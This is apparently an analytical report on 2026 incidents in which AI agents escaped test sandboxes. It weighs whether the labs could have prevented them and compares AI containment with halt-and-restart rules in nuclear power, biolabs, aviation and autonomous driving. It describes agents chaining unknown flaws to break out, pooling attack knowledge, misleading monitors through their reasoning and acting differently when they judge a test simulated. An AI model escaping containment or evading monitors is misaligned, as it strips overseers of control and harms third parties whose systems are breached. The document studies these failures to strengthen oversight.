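Heidy Khlaaf thinks OpenAI could have contained its agents and did not bother. She is a former OpenAI safety engineer who now works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She says "very basic engineering practices" would have "perfectly prevented" the Hugging Face breach. She also thinks that talking about models as if they had a will of their own lets OpenAI escape responsibility and makes its products look unstoppable.

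Much of OpenAI's own account supports her. The company already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. It had warning signs in May. It also gave the agents a great deal of computing time and tasks that may have had no solution. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, 93 per cent came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

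"Perfectly" is too strong, though. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining flaws nobody had known about. Khlaaf could reply that a careful engineer expects unknown flaws and builds several barriers, so that one unexpected failure does not let the agents out. That would be a fair criticism of OpenAI, but Khlaaf would also be conceding that sandboxes can fail in ways their builders do not foresee.

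Kate Klonick, a law professor, takes a similar view to Khlaaf's in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). She quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the breach "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and concludes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". She wrote in July, before OpenAI published its full findings, and her description turned out to fit Anthropic and Google better than it fits OpenAI.

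Toner thinks the problem is deeper, saying that AI developers had long expected an incident of this kind and that even the top people in the field "still don't know how to prevent it". Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, agrees that no lab has a robust solution. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, expects matters to get worse. She told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because a lab can strengthen its sandboxes but will have much more capable agents in six months. If those agents have the same motives, they will look just as hard for the remaining holes.

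Khlaaf and Toner disagree less than they seem to, because Khlaaf is talking about one breach and Toner about a class of them. Running the monitors might well have stopped the July attack even if nobody knows how to stop every attack of that kind.

Cotra's argument also depends on defences improving more slowly than agents do, which is not certain. OpenAI now uses its own models to search for weaknesses in its sandboxes, so more capable models should help the defenders too. The defenders can also unplug the machine. But Cotra is right that they have to find every serious hole, while the agents need only one chain of them.

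### Evidence that would separate "did not" from "cannot"

One useful test is to replay an escape with the missing safeguards switched on. OpenAI did this and says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That supports Khlaaf, but OpenAI had already used lessons from the breach to make its monitors better at spotting such behaviour. A fairer replay would use only the monitors that existed at the start of July.

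When Anthropic replayed its incidents, new monitors that can block a model during its work reliably caught the behaviour. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the worst case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. So even a running monitor can fail because of misleading reasoning from the model it monitors.

Whether future repairs work would be better evidence than any replay. A lab could run every safeguard it knows of, record how often each new model escapes, and let outsiders check the figures. If the rate stayed close to zero as the models improved, the failures of 2026 would look like carelessness. If it rose despite the safeguards, Toner and Cotra would be right. The first result is due soon, since Cotra's six months end around the beginning of March 2027.

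Such figures would need careful reading, because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is in a test. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation, the model from the original incident took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their lower rate does not show how they would treat a real target.

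To show that containment is impossible, someone would also have to show that complete isolation fails. Anthropic believes that none of its first four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's sandboxes in July were not fully cut off because the models needed to install software. A lab could run its most dangerous tests on machines with no outside connection. The work would be slower and the tests less realistic, but the lab would still have a known method of containment.

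A lab cannot isolate an agent from the internet if the experiment needs the live web. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was researching public spending, and a lab that wants to see how an agent behaves on real websites has to let it visit some. The lab can restrict which sites the agent visits and what it does there, or build a copy of part of the web. Beyond that, the main safeguard is the agent's own good behaviour, which no lab knows how to guarantee. If any current experiment is impossible to contain, it is probably one that needs the live web.

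A lab may also fail to contain an experiment for reasons that have little to do with the model. On 20 September, OpenAI's automatic stop did not work, and its staff had set a detector for unusual network traffic to ignore the environment in question. Both were ordinary, avoidable mistakes, but OpenAI made them within two months of the most publicised containment failure in the industry's history, while it was spending heavily on preventing another. If a company keeps making such mistakes under those conditions, it hardly matters to people outside it that a better-run company could have avoided them.

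Khlaaf's reading puts more blame on the labs than Toner's does, yet it justifies a shorter halt. If a lab skipped known safeguards, it should stop the tests in question until it has installed them, which might take weeks. In that case, Huang's case for closing a lab would not apply, and regulators would know what to require. Klonick suggests incident reporting, independent audits, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for internal tests.

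If Toner is right, the July breach is easier to forgive, but a lab that halts work cannot say when it will be safe to resume. The halt would, however, cover only models too capable for existing methods to contain. Khlaaf suspects that labs like the story of the unstoppable model because it excuses them. But by Huang's reasoning, a lab that really had such a model would have to give up that line of work.

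A recurring failure justifies a halt even before anyone has settled which of them is right. After 20 September, OpenAI could no longer cite its August repairs as proof that it could keep its most capable models off the internet. It needed new evidence before continuing, and it seems to have accepted this, since it paused all work in which those models use tools.

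## When other engineering fields stop work

A nuclear reactor's licence specifies how long the reactor may run with a backup pump out of order and what must happen after that, so the operator does not have to decide whether the fault is a lapse or a sign of something worse. Other fields leave more to judgement. Their stopping rules differ in what triggers a halt, how much work it covers, who orders it and who allows the work to resume.

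### Nuclear power

American power reactors run under technical specifications, a set of limits and conditions in the operating licence. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.36, governs their contents (eCFR, *Technical specifications*). The reactor's owner derives the limits from a safety analysis, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves them. In an NRC example, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so that becomes the limit. Above that pressure, the analysis no longer shows that the reactor is safe.

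The most serious limits, called safety limits, protect the physical barriers that keep radioactivity in. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, notify the NRC and find out why it happened. The operator then needs formal authorisation from the NRC to restart (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*). The rule also requires automatic protective devices that act before the reactor reaches a safety limit.

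Limiting conditions for operation, which apply much earlier, set the minimum performance that the reactor's equipment needs for safe operation. When a reactor does not meet one, the operator must shut it down or follow a remedy that the specifications permit, until the reactor can meet the condition again. The conditions cover the instruments that would detect a serious weakening of the cooling system, the assumptions behind the accident analysis, the equipment that would limit an accident, and anything else that experience or risk assessment has shown to matter for public safety.

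Many of these conditions concern backups. The NRC expects every redundant part of a safety system to work, so that no single failure can disable the whole system. If one of a reactor's two emergency pumps breaks down, the other could still do the job, but the operator has a fixed time to repair the broken pump or put the plant into a safe condition. One reactor's specifications, which the NRC has published, also cover situations too severe for the listed remedies. In those situations, the reactor must go straight to hot shutdown, in which the nuclear reaction has stopped but the cooling system is still hot. It must reach cold shutdown within the next 36 hours unless the operator corrects the problem.

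A reactor may therefore have to shut down even when nothing has leaked and the remaining pump works. Once the reactor meets the condition again, the operator may restart it without asking the NRC. The NRC can still check compliance because the conditions are specific, the rule requires regular tests of the equipment, and the agency keeps its own inspectors at every plant.

The rule is slightly different for plants that reprocess used nuclear fuel. If one step of the process fails to meet its condition, the operator only has to shut down that step or follow a permitted remedy. If the plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator does not have to shut anything down when that would further reduce the margin of safety. A halt can itself be dangerous, so anyone planning one has to know what is safe to switch off.

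### A laboratory that fell short on containment

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies Ebola and other deadly pathogens. A laboratory must register with a federal programme to work with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins the government controls most tightly, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can suspend that registration.

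In 2018 a storm flooded the steam plant that sterilised the institute's wastewater, and the institute switched to a chemical system. CDC inspectors found violations in June 2019, according to Army Times (2019). The Independent reported that mechanical failures had caused leaks and that researchers had not properly followed the rules. In July the CDC suspended the institute's registration until it corrected the deficiencies, and all its research on select agents stopped.

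The U.S. Army (2020), which owns the laboratory, maintains that the public was never at risk and that nobody detected an infectious agent outside the containment areas. The suspension did not depend on whether that was true. The CDC had to show only that the laboratory's safeguards fell short of the rules, not that a pathogen had escaped, so the burden of proof was on the laboratory.

In November 2019 the CDC lifted part of the suspension, but the Army and the CDC both had to approve each set of studies. After another site visit, the CDC restored the full registration on 27 March 2020, about eight months after suspending it. Meanwhile, the institute kept working on the new coronavirus because the virus was not a select agent. The legal list of select agents made it clear which work had to stop, but did not guarantee that it was the right work to stop.

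The same institute had once halted work without an outside order. In February 2009 its commander froze research on select agents after staff found problems in the system for tracking them, as the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research* describes. The inventory that followed turned up more than 9,000 vials that were not in the institute's records.

### Two airliners and two kinds of restart

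Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in less than five months, a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Airlines and regulators in dozens of countries grounded the MAX while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still reaffirming its safety, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). On 12 March the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said in a statement on its MAX updates page (2021) that the agency's review so far gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", but he grounded it the next day.

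By then investigators had new evidence from the wreckage, and better satellite tracking of the Ethiopian flight made the two crashes look more alike. The grounding order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites only the "possibility of a shared cause". American law lets the head of the FAA issue immediate orders in an emergency, and Elwell did not have to prove that the aircraft was defective. He had let the MAX keep flying on 12 March because he lacked evidence against it, but a day later he grounded it on a well-founded suspicion.

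The FAA could have acted sooner. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A congressional committee made the analysis public a year later.

The order covered every MAX that an American airline flew and every MAX in American territory. An aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers, for instance to move aircraft into storage or to test repairs, which let Boeing work on a solution.

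Before lifting the order, the FAA established that the crashes did have a common cause in the aircraft's automated flight controls. It published its proposed design changes for comment in August 2020 and reviewed pilot training with regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union. Steve Dickson, by then head of the agency, flew the aircraft himself. Throughout, the agency refused to set a date for the aircraft's return. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Airlines still had to modify their aircraft and retrain their pilots before carrying passengers, and the FAA inspected each newly built MAX itself.

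Five months later Boeing found a manufacturing fault that could affect a backup power unit. This time it advised airlines to take some of their MAX aircraft out of service without waiting for an order.

The British authorities had handled an earlier restart differently. De Havilland's Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, entered service in 1952. On 10 January 1954, one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), suspended its Comet passenger flights at once, but the government left the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness in force.

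According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), a committee from the airline, the manufacturer de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which certified aircraft, considered vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, metal fatigue in the wings, weak windows and engine fire as possible causes. It thought fire was the most likely cause and recommended modifications to guard against a wide range of faults. De Havilland's designers did not suspect fatigue in the cabin, because a test cabin had withstood about 18,000 cycles of pressure.

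The Air Registration Board's chairman, Lord Brabazon, told the minister responsible for aviation that nobody had established a definite reason for the accident, but that the modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Air Safety Board also admitted that the cause was unknown and might also explain a Comet crash near Calcutta the previous year. It still saw no reason for special restrictions, because it believed everything humanly possible had been done. The minister gave permission, and passenger flights resumed on 23 March, ten weeks after the crash, while the navy was still recovering wreckage from the sea.

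On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. BOAC immediately stopped its Comet flights again. By 12 April the minister had withdrawn the aircraft's certificate.

Government engineers then put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of flight. The fuselage split at the corner of a window after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including those it had made in service. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900. In February 1955 the minister told Parliament that the court of inquiry had attributed the Elba crash to fatigue in the pressure cabin (Hansard, 1955). The Naples wreckage was too deep to salvage, so the court could not be certain about that crash.

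De Havilland's fatigue test had been misleading because its engineers ran it on a cabin they had already raised to twice its working pressure to prove its strength. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that this overload had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet that carried passengers. From 1956, British rules required manufacturers to run the fatigue test on a cabin they had not used for strength tests.

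Outside approval did not keep the Comet's passengers safe. The minister, who did not work for the airline, approved the restart on the advice of two boards. But Brabazon sat on both, and airlines and manufacturers had seats on the one he chaired. Everyone also relied on the same flawed test. An adviser who insisted on finding the cause before flights resumed, as the FAA later did for the MAX, would have kept the Comet on the ground. The drawback is that investigators may take a long time to find a cause, or never find one. Comets carried no airline passengers for four years, until a redesigned version entered service.

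### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, in every city where it operated. Arizona's governor suspended its right to test in the state a week later, on 26 March. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, gives a detailed account.

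Before the crash, Uber had removed two safeguards. It switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking because of concerns that the Volvo radar would interfere with Uber's own. It also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. A reactor operator who took two safety systems out of service would have had to restore them within a set time or shut down. Arizona had no comparable condition for test cars, so Uber was not required to stop testing until after the fatal crash.

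Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, after an internal review and an external one it had commissioned. It had turned Volvo's automatic braking back on, put a second person in each car, and begun using a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. It tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour, whereas the car in Tempe had been going about 45 before the crash. Uber also replayed the crash in a simulation and reported that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

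Nobody outside Uber had to approve this restart. Pennsylvania offered a permit for self-driving tests but didn't require one. Uber and the five other companies testing in the state all applied anyway, and each got the permit after officials asked for more documents or explanations. State officials told the NTSB that companies wanted the permit as a stamp of approval.

Uber's halt applied only to its own cars. When the NTSB published its report 20 months after the crash, Arizona had not changed its requirements, and any other developer could still test there as Uber had. The NTSB wanted the state to require a safety plan from every developer and have experts evaluate it before allowing tests. It also wanted the federal government to make safety reports mandatory.

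California already had such a permit system when a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car had struck her first and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet, according to a consent order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Cruise gave the agency a video of the whole event but left the dragging out of its written report.

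On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four grounds from existing regulations, including that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The Robot Report notes that Cruise disputed the accusation of withholding information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The suspension had no end date, and the department would lift it only when Cruise had met the requirements "to the department's satisfaction".

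Cruise went further than the state had ordered. Within three days it paused driverless operations nationwide, saying it wanted to "rebuild public trust" (Fortune, 2023). It recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete report, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*. In 2024 it returned to the roads in a few cities with people at the wheel or supervising, but the driverless service never resumed. General Motors ended the business in December 2024, citing growing competition among its reasons (Fortune, 2024).

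The suspension lasted longer than Cruise could afford, and the wording of its permit was only one reason. A regulator depends on the operator for most of what it knows about an accident. If the regulator believes the operator has misled it, it has less reason to trust the operator's evidence for a restart.

### Workers who may stop a job, and engineers who must speak up

After Tempe, Uber let any employee in its self-driving division report a safety concern and request that testing stop. Some hazardous industries let workers stop the job themselves, a power they call stop-work authority. American rules for offshore drilling have required it since 2013. Everyone on a rig has the authority and the responsibility to halt work that poses an imminent danger of death, serious injury or major environmental damage. Colleagues must comply immediately, and the operator may not punish anyone for using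 the authority. The US Department of Energy gives a similar right to contractors' workers at its sites, including those that handle nuclear materials.

Such a stop usually covers a single task, and someone within the operation can end it. On an offshore rig, the person with ultimate authority over the work decides when the danger has passed and must record that decision in writing. Because stops are limited in this way, a worker can act on a reasonable suspicion without shutting down the whole business.

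Stop-work authority only helps if somebody uses it. The 2013 rule was part of the response to the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which killed 11 workers. The rig's owner, Transocean, already had a stop-work policy. On the day of the explosion, the crew got a worrying result from a pressure test on the well, convinced themselves it had a harmless explanation and carried on.

Professional codes put a further duty on individual engineers. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to put the public's safety, health and welfare first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If an employer insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards, the engineer must refuse to sign them, "notify the proper authorities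 and withdraw from further service on the project". Under a similar code, which two large computing societies adopted in the late 1990s, software engineers should approve software only if they have good grounds to believe it is safe, and should disclose dangers to the appropriate people or authorities.

The instruction to notify and withdraw is directly relevant to the claim that asking for rules does not fulfill a duty to stop. An engineer who reported the faulty plans but kept working on them would have done only half of what the code requires, as would one who resigned without reporting them. However, the code applies to individuals, and a professional society can at most expel a member. State licensing boards enforce similar duties on licensed engineers, but a company does not have to stop a project because one engineer has left it.

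### The geneticists who stopped first

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and other scientists worried about what would happen if the altered bacteria got out, so Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 the technique had become much easier, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks.

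The academy set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories asked only for careful thought before experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. There had been no accident, and they acknowledged that they were acting on potential risks that nobody had demonstrated.

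They asked for regulation in the same letter. They wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year to decide how the work could go on.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched its estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need stronger physical barriers, and researchers would use weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The moratorium had lasted seven months, and by Berg's account researchers everywhere had observed it.

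The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They bound the institutions it funded, but private companies could choose whether to follow them. The NIH relaxed them considerably over the following years, as the feared dangers failed to appear.

This is the only one of these cases in which the people doing the work stopped before an accident had happened or a rule required it. Stopping was easier because the field was small, much of it relied on the same public money, and few people yet had a commercial stake in it. The moratorium also covered only particular experiments, and a planned meeting might end it, so nobody had to give up the research indefinitely.

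The geneticists also wrote most of the terms for resuming their work, and some people were unhappy with that. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban on the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel of residents heard evidence for several months and recommended that the work go ahead with additional safeguards. The council made those safeguards law in early 1977, so after a short delay, people with no stake in the research had decided what risk their city would accept.

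### Narrow stops and outside permission

| Case | What triggered the stop | What stopped | Who stopped it | Who allowed the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor that misses a limiting condition | Safety equipment out of order | One reactor, unless a permitted remedy applies | The operator, as the licence requires | The operator, once the reactor meets the condition |
| Reactor that exceeds a safety limit | A measured limit | One reactor | The operator, as the licence requires | The NRC |
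| Fort Detrick, 2019 | Inadequate containment | Research on select agents | The CDC | The CDC, in stages |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | A possible shared cause of two crashes | Passenger flights of one type | The FAA, in the United States | The FAA |
| Comet, January 1954 | One crash | One airline's passenger flights of one type | The airline | The minister |
| Uber, 2018 | One death | Self-driving tests on public roads | Uber, then Arizona | Uber, with a voluntary permit |
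| Cruise, 2023 | A crash and the alleged misreporting of safety information | Driverless cars | California, then Cruise nationwide | Nobody, as General Motors closed the business |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Possible danger, with no accident | Two kinds of experiment | The researchers | The researchers, then the NIH |

None of these stops was an order to close a company or end a field of research. Most allowed the work needed to fix the problem, such as Boeing's test flights. Huang's remark about shutting the labs down is far more drastic than anything in the table, while his advice at the summit to take a break is closer to normal practice.

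Reactors shut down when conditions written in advance are met, and such conditions also triggered the stops at Fort Detrick and in California. The conditions differ greatly in precision. An operator can read a pressure gauge, but California's regulators had to judge whether Cruise posed an "unreasonable risk". The FAA's emergency power leaves even more to judgement, and Elwell reached opposite conclusions on consecutive days. BOAC and Uber had no written condition and stopped only after people had died. The more precise conditions, at reactors and at Fort Detrick, can stop work while harm is only possible. The geneticists also stopped at that stage without a written condition, but they are only one case.

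These cases all ended in a halt, so they show how one can work but provide little evidence of how often operators continue when they should stop. The Boeing 737 MAX flew for more than four months after its first crash, even though one of the world's most experienced regulators oversaw it.

An outsider usually decides when work may resume, and the exceptions are mostly small or easy to check, like a repaired pump. Uber doesn't fit this pattern, because it largely decided for itself to restart a programme that had killed someone. The Comet case shows that outside permission can be a weak safeguard when the outsiders rely on the operator's evidence and do not insist on knowing the cause.

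Operators often stopped before governments acted. BOAC suspended its flights immediately after each crash, while the minister withdrew the Comet's certificate only after the second. Uber stopped a week before Arizona suspended it, and the geneticists stopped almost two years before the NIH issued its guidelines. These cases support the claim that a developer can act before any regulator does. But legal orders covered more companies. The FAA's order bound every American airline that flew the MAX, whereas Uber's decision did not prevent other companies from making the same mistakes on the same roads.

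## How far the comparison with engineering holds for AI

Huang advises a lab whose experiment has escaped to find the cause, fix it and improve the process to prevent another escape. Zinner reports that he told Klein, "It's as simple as engineering." Huang offered Nvidia, where he was then chief executive, as the model. Nvidia has since announced his resignation.

### What the verification figures assume

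Huang put verification at about 80 per cent at Nvidia and roughly the reverse at the AI labs, but it is unclear what he was measuring. Zinner gives the percentages as shares of the company, Dina as shares of its effort, and 董 as shares of its research and development resources. The figures are rough estimates, and Huang is an outsider to the AI labs.

Huang wants the labs to flip the ratio of capability work to evaluation, which they could do in two ways. Suppose a lab spends 80 units of computing on capability and 20 on evaluation. If it flips the ratio without buying more chips, its capability work shrinks by three-quarters. If it keeps its capability work at 80 units, it has to raise evaluation to 320 and buy four times as much computing overall. Huang clearly has growth in mind. "A.I. needs to accelerate to be safe," he said, and he would not be surprised if the extra testing multiplied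 the computing needed to develop a model by ten. Nvidia would sell many more chips that way, but he could still be right that the labs test too little.

Verification works for chips because engineers know what a correct chip does. A specification defines the result each instruction must produce, and engineers check simulations of the design against it before manufacturing. In 1994 a mathematician, Thomas Nicely, found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong, a fault that cost Intel $475 million. Intel had missed it before the chip went on sale, but nobody could dispute Nicely's examples, because division has a right answer.

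Engineers also need to know how a design might fail, which even chipmakers have not always foreseen. In January 2018 security researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in most modern processors that lets one program work out another's secrets from tiny differences in timing. The processors gave the right answers, but their specifications did not cover this sort of leak, so a chip could pass every check against its specification and still have the weakness.

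A sandbox can have a fairly clear specification too, such as that nothing may pass in or out except through approved connections. Alignment is much harder to specify, because nobody can write down every unacceptable way of reaching a goal. But even for a sandbox, the list of ways to fail is incomplete. In July OpenAI's agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about. In September, when a model reached the internet but learned nothing useful there, OpenAI's monitor sometimes concluded that the model had failed to get through, a mistake the monitor's designers had apparently not foreseen.

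Another problem with copying Nvidia is that a hacking evaluation runs the real model, whereas a faulty chip in a simulation cannot hurt anyone. If a lab runs ten times as many of these evaluations in the same sandbox, its models get about ten times as many chances to escape. More testing is therefore good advice only for a lab that has already improved its containment.

### The virology comparison

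Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, thinks other sciences would never get away with what the AI labs have done. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells the year's incidents as news about virology. A new virus leaks from Lab 1 and infects a competitor, and another reaches Europe. Lab 2 also leaks a virus, perhaps several, and isn't sure how many hosts have been infected. Labs 3 and 4 then announce leaks. An imaginary bystander first suggests finding out whether work can safely continue, then stricter regulation, then outside oversight, but the labs carry on.

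Rasmussen adds that real virologists answer to their institutions and to local, federal and sometimes international rules. "We do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks," she writes. The bystander's first suggestion is ordinary practice in her field, as shown by the suspension at Fort Detrick, where work stopped though nobody had fallen ill.

Rasmussen's comparison is less convincing about the danger. A virus copies itself in the people it infects, so a laboratory cannot recall it. As far as the labs have disclosed, the agents that escaped in 2026 were still running on computers that the labs or their contractors controlled, and ending the run stopped the intrusion. She partly concedes the point, since her fictional viruses do not make anyone very sick. The difference would disappear if a model copied itself to someone else's machines and kept running there.

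She may also be too generous to her own field. Its most contested work is gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn what to prepare for. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* describes the best-known example, in which two research groups published evidence in 2012 that just five mutations could let a deadly bird flu spread between mammals. American funders have since largely abandoned such work, but it remains legal, and outsiders can see little of what private laboratories do.

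Gain-of-function research resembles a hacking evaluation in that researchers deliberately work with a dangerous ability in order to defend against it, and outsiders bear part of the risk. Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on New York's city council, draws the parallel in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), where he calls the Hugging Face breach AI's own version of a lab leak. The White House moved in July 2026 to ban federal funding of gain-of-function research, but Borelli thinks doing anything similar to AI would be extreme. He wants compulsory incident reports, federal attention to systems that companies use only internally, and "speed limits" and brakes.

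The virologists have their own grievance, which affects what they say about AI. Amodei's September essay described researchers using Anthropic's model Claude to modify viruses, and *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) collects the angry replies. Rasmussen accused AI companies of talking about imaginary bioweapons to keep the safety of their own products from scrutiny, and called this "an attempt at evading regulation". The charge is odd because the companies are asking for regulation, but it makes more sense if she means that they want rules about other people's experiments. Kristian Andersen, of Scripps Research, objected that a company like Anthropic can decide by itself that a line of biology is dangerous and "just shut it down". An AI company can cut a virologist off from its models overnight, but no one has comparable standing authority over the company's own tests.

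### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Rasmussen compares how society treats two kinds of laboratory. Other researchers have tried to use the methods of safety engineering on AI directly.

Traditional hazard analysis looks for parts that might break, and it works best on systems that behave predictably and do not learn. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI often violates both conditions. It proposes using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which safety engineers have applied in other hazardous industries for years. This method treats safety as a matter of control, in which a controller, either a person or a machine, keeps a process within safe limits. The controller monitors the process through sensors and acts on it through actuators. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed,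 for instance because the controller's model of the process is wrong.

An analyst first names the losses to prevent and the states that could lead to them, then draws the control structure. Next, the analyst asks which commands would be dangerous to give, to withhold or to give too late, and works out how each mistake could happen.

OpenAI's incident of 20 September suits this method well. One sensor, the monitor, worked, but another was set to ignore the environment in question. The actuator, the automatic stop, failed, and the human controllers were unsure what to do. OpenAI's public summary of its safety case does not cover what should happen after a monitor detects an escape, although Zinner acknowledges that the full internal document may. An analyst who had asked how a command to stop might come too late would have had a good chance of finding these problems before the run began.

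To that extent Huang is right that engineering has the tools. But Barrett and colleagues analyse only one simple kind of control system while it is operating. They leave for later work any system with an AI that modifies its own training or with several AI agents, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their framework also assumes that a powerful model already exists, so it does not address whether anyone should train a stronger one. They call its use on AI that matches or exceeds human ability an open question, on which there can be no evidence yet.

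GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* comes closer to a stopping rule. It proposes physical containment standards for "self-driving" laboratories, where AI runs biological experiments. The standards include conditions under which an experiment should halt for review. These are much like a reactor's operating conditions, and an AI developer could write similar ones for its sandboxes.

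### Four differences

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argued in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for their history to serve as a road map. A reader may accept this in general but doubt that it holds for containment.

Unlike a bridge, an AI agent under test may look for weaknesses in its sandbox that would let it out. Huang dislikes this way of talking. According to 冷眸, he told Klein that AI has no willpower, "only electrical power", and that an agent is a piece of software pursuing an objective. He may well be right about willpower, but a program doesn't need it to try one thing after another until something works, and in doing so it will find a hole that ordinary wear and tear would never have exposed.

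Security engineers already defend systems against intelligent attackers, and they routinely study live computer viruses on isolated machines. But a backup barrier can add less protection against an intelligent agent than against an ordinary fault. Suppose that a sandbox has two barriers, each of which fails in 1 run in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 run in 10,000. But an agent that has got through one barrier may then attack the other. If it succeeds one time in five, the chance that both fail is 1 in 500, twenty times higher. These figures are invented, but OpenAI faces the same problem. It is responding to the September incident with two independent layers of blocking, and the second will add much less protection than it seems to if the same trick defeats both.

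Another difference is that nobody fully knows what a new model can do until someone tests it. A nuclear engineer can calculate the pressure in a pipe before switching anything on. Test pilots and drug developers cannot know as much in advance, so they start small. A pilot flies a new aircraft well within its expected limits and extends them flight by flight, and the first people to take a new drug get a low dose. A lab could likewise test a model first without tools, then with a few tools for a short time, and only later in long runs with many agents. It could also test partly trained versions. The method isn't perfect, because some abilities appear only in the full test, but that is a reason to take small steps. The July agents, for example, worked out much of their attack by pooling what they knew, which a test of one agent would have missed.

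A more serious difficulty is that there is no accepted way to show that containment will hold for the next model. Klein has argued in a video essay that labs should have to demonstrate that AI capable of improving itself is safe before they pursue it. That would be hard to demonstrate for sandboxes, because containing one model is weak evidence that a sandbox will contain a more capable one. Researchers are working on partial methods, such as *SLEIGHT-Bench*, a benchmark Anthropic published in May 2026 that collects records of evasive behaviour exploiting blind spots in AI monitors. The benchmark can show that a monitor needs work, but a monitor that does well on it may still have blind spots that nobody has thought to include.

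OpenAI's handling of the model from the September incident illustrates the difficulty. The model escaped even though its training had correctly penalised this kind of escape. OpenAI decided to abandon it and start a new training run. Discarding a faulty part is good engineering practice, but an engineer would want to know why the replacement should be better. OpenAI can explain how it is repairing the sandbox, but it is less able to explain why the next model would not try to escape too.

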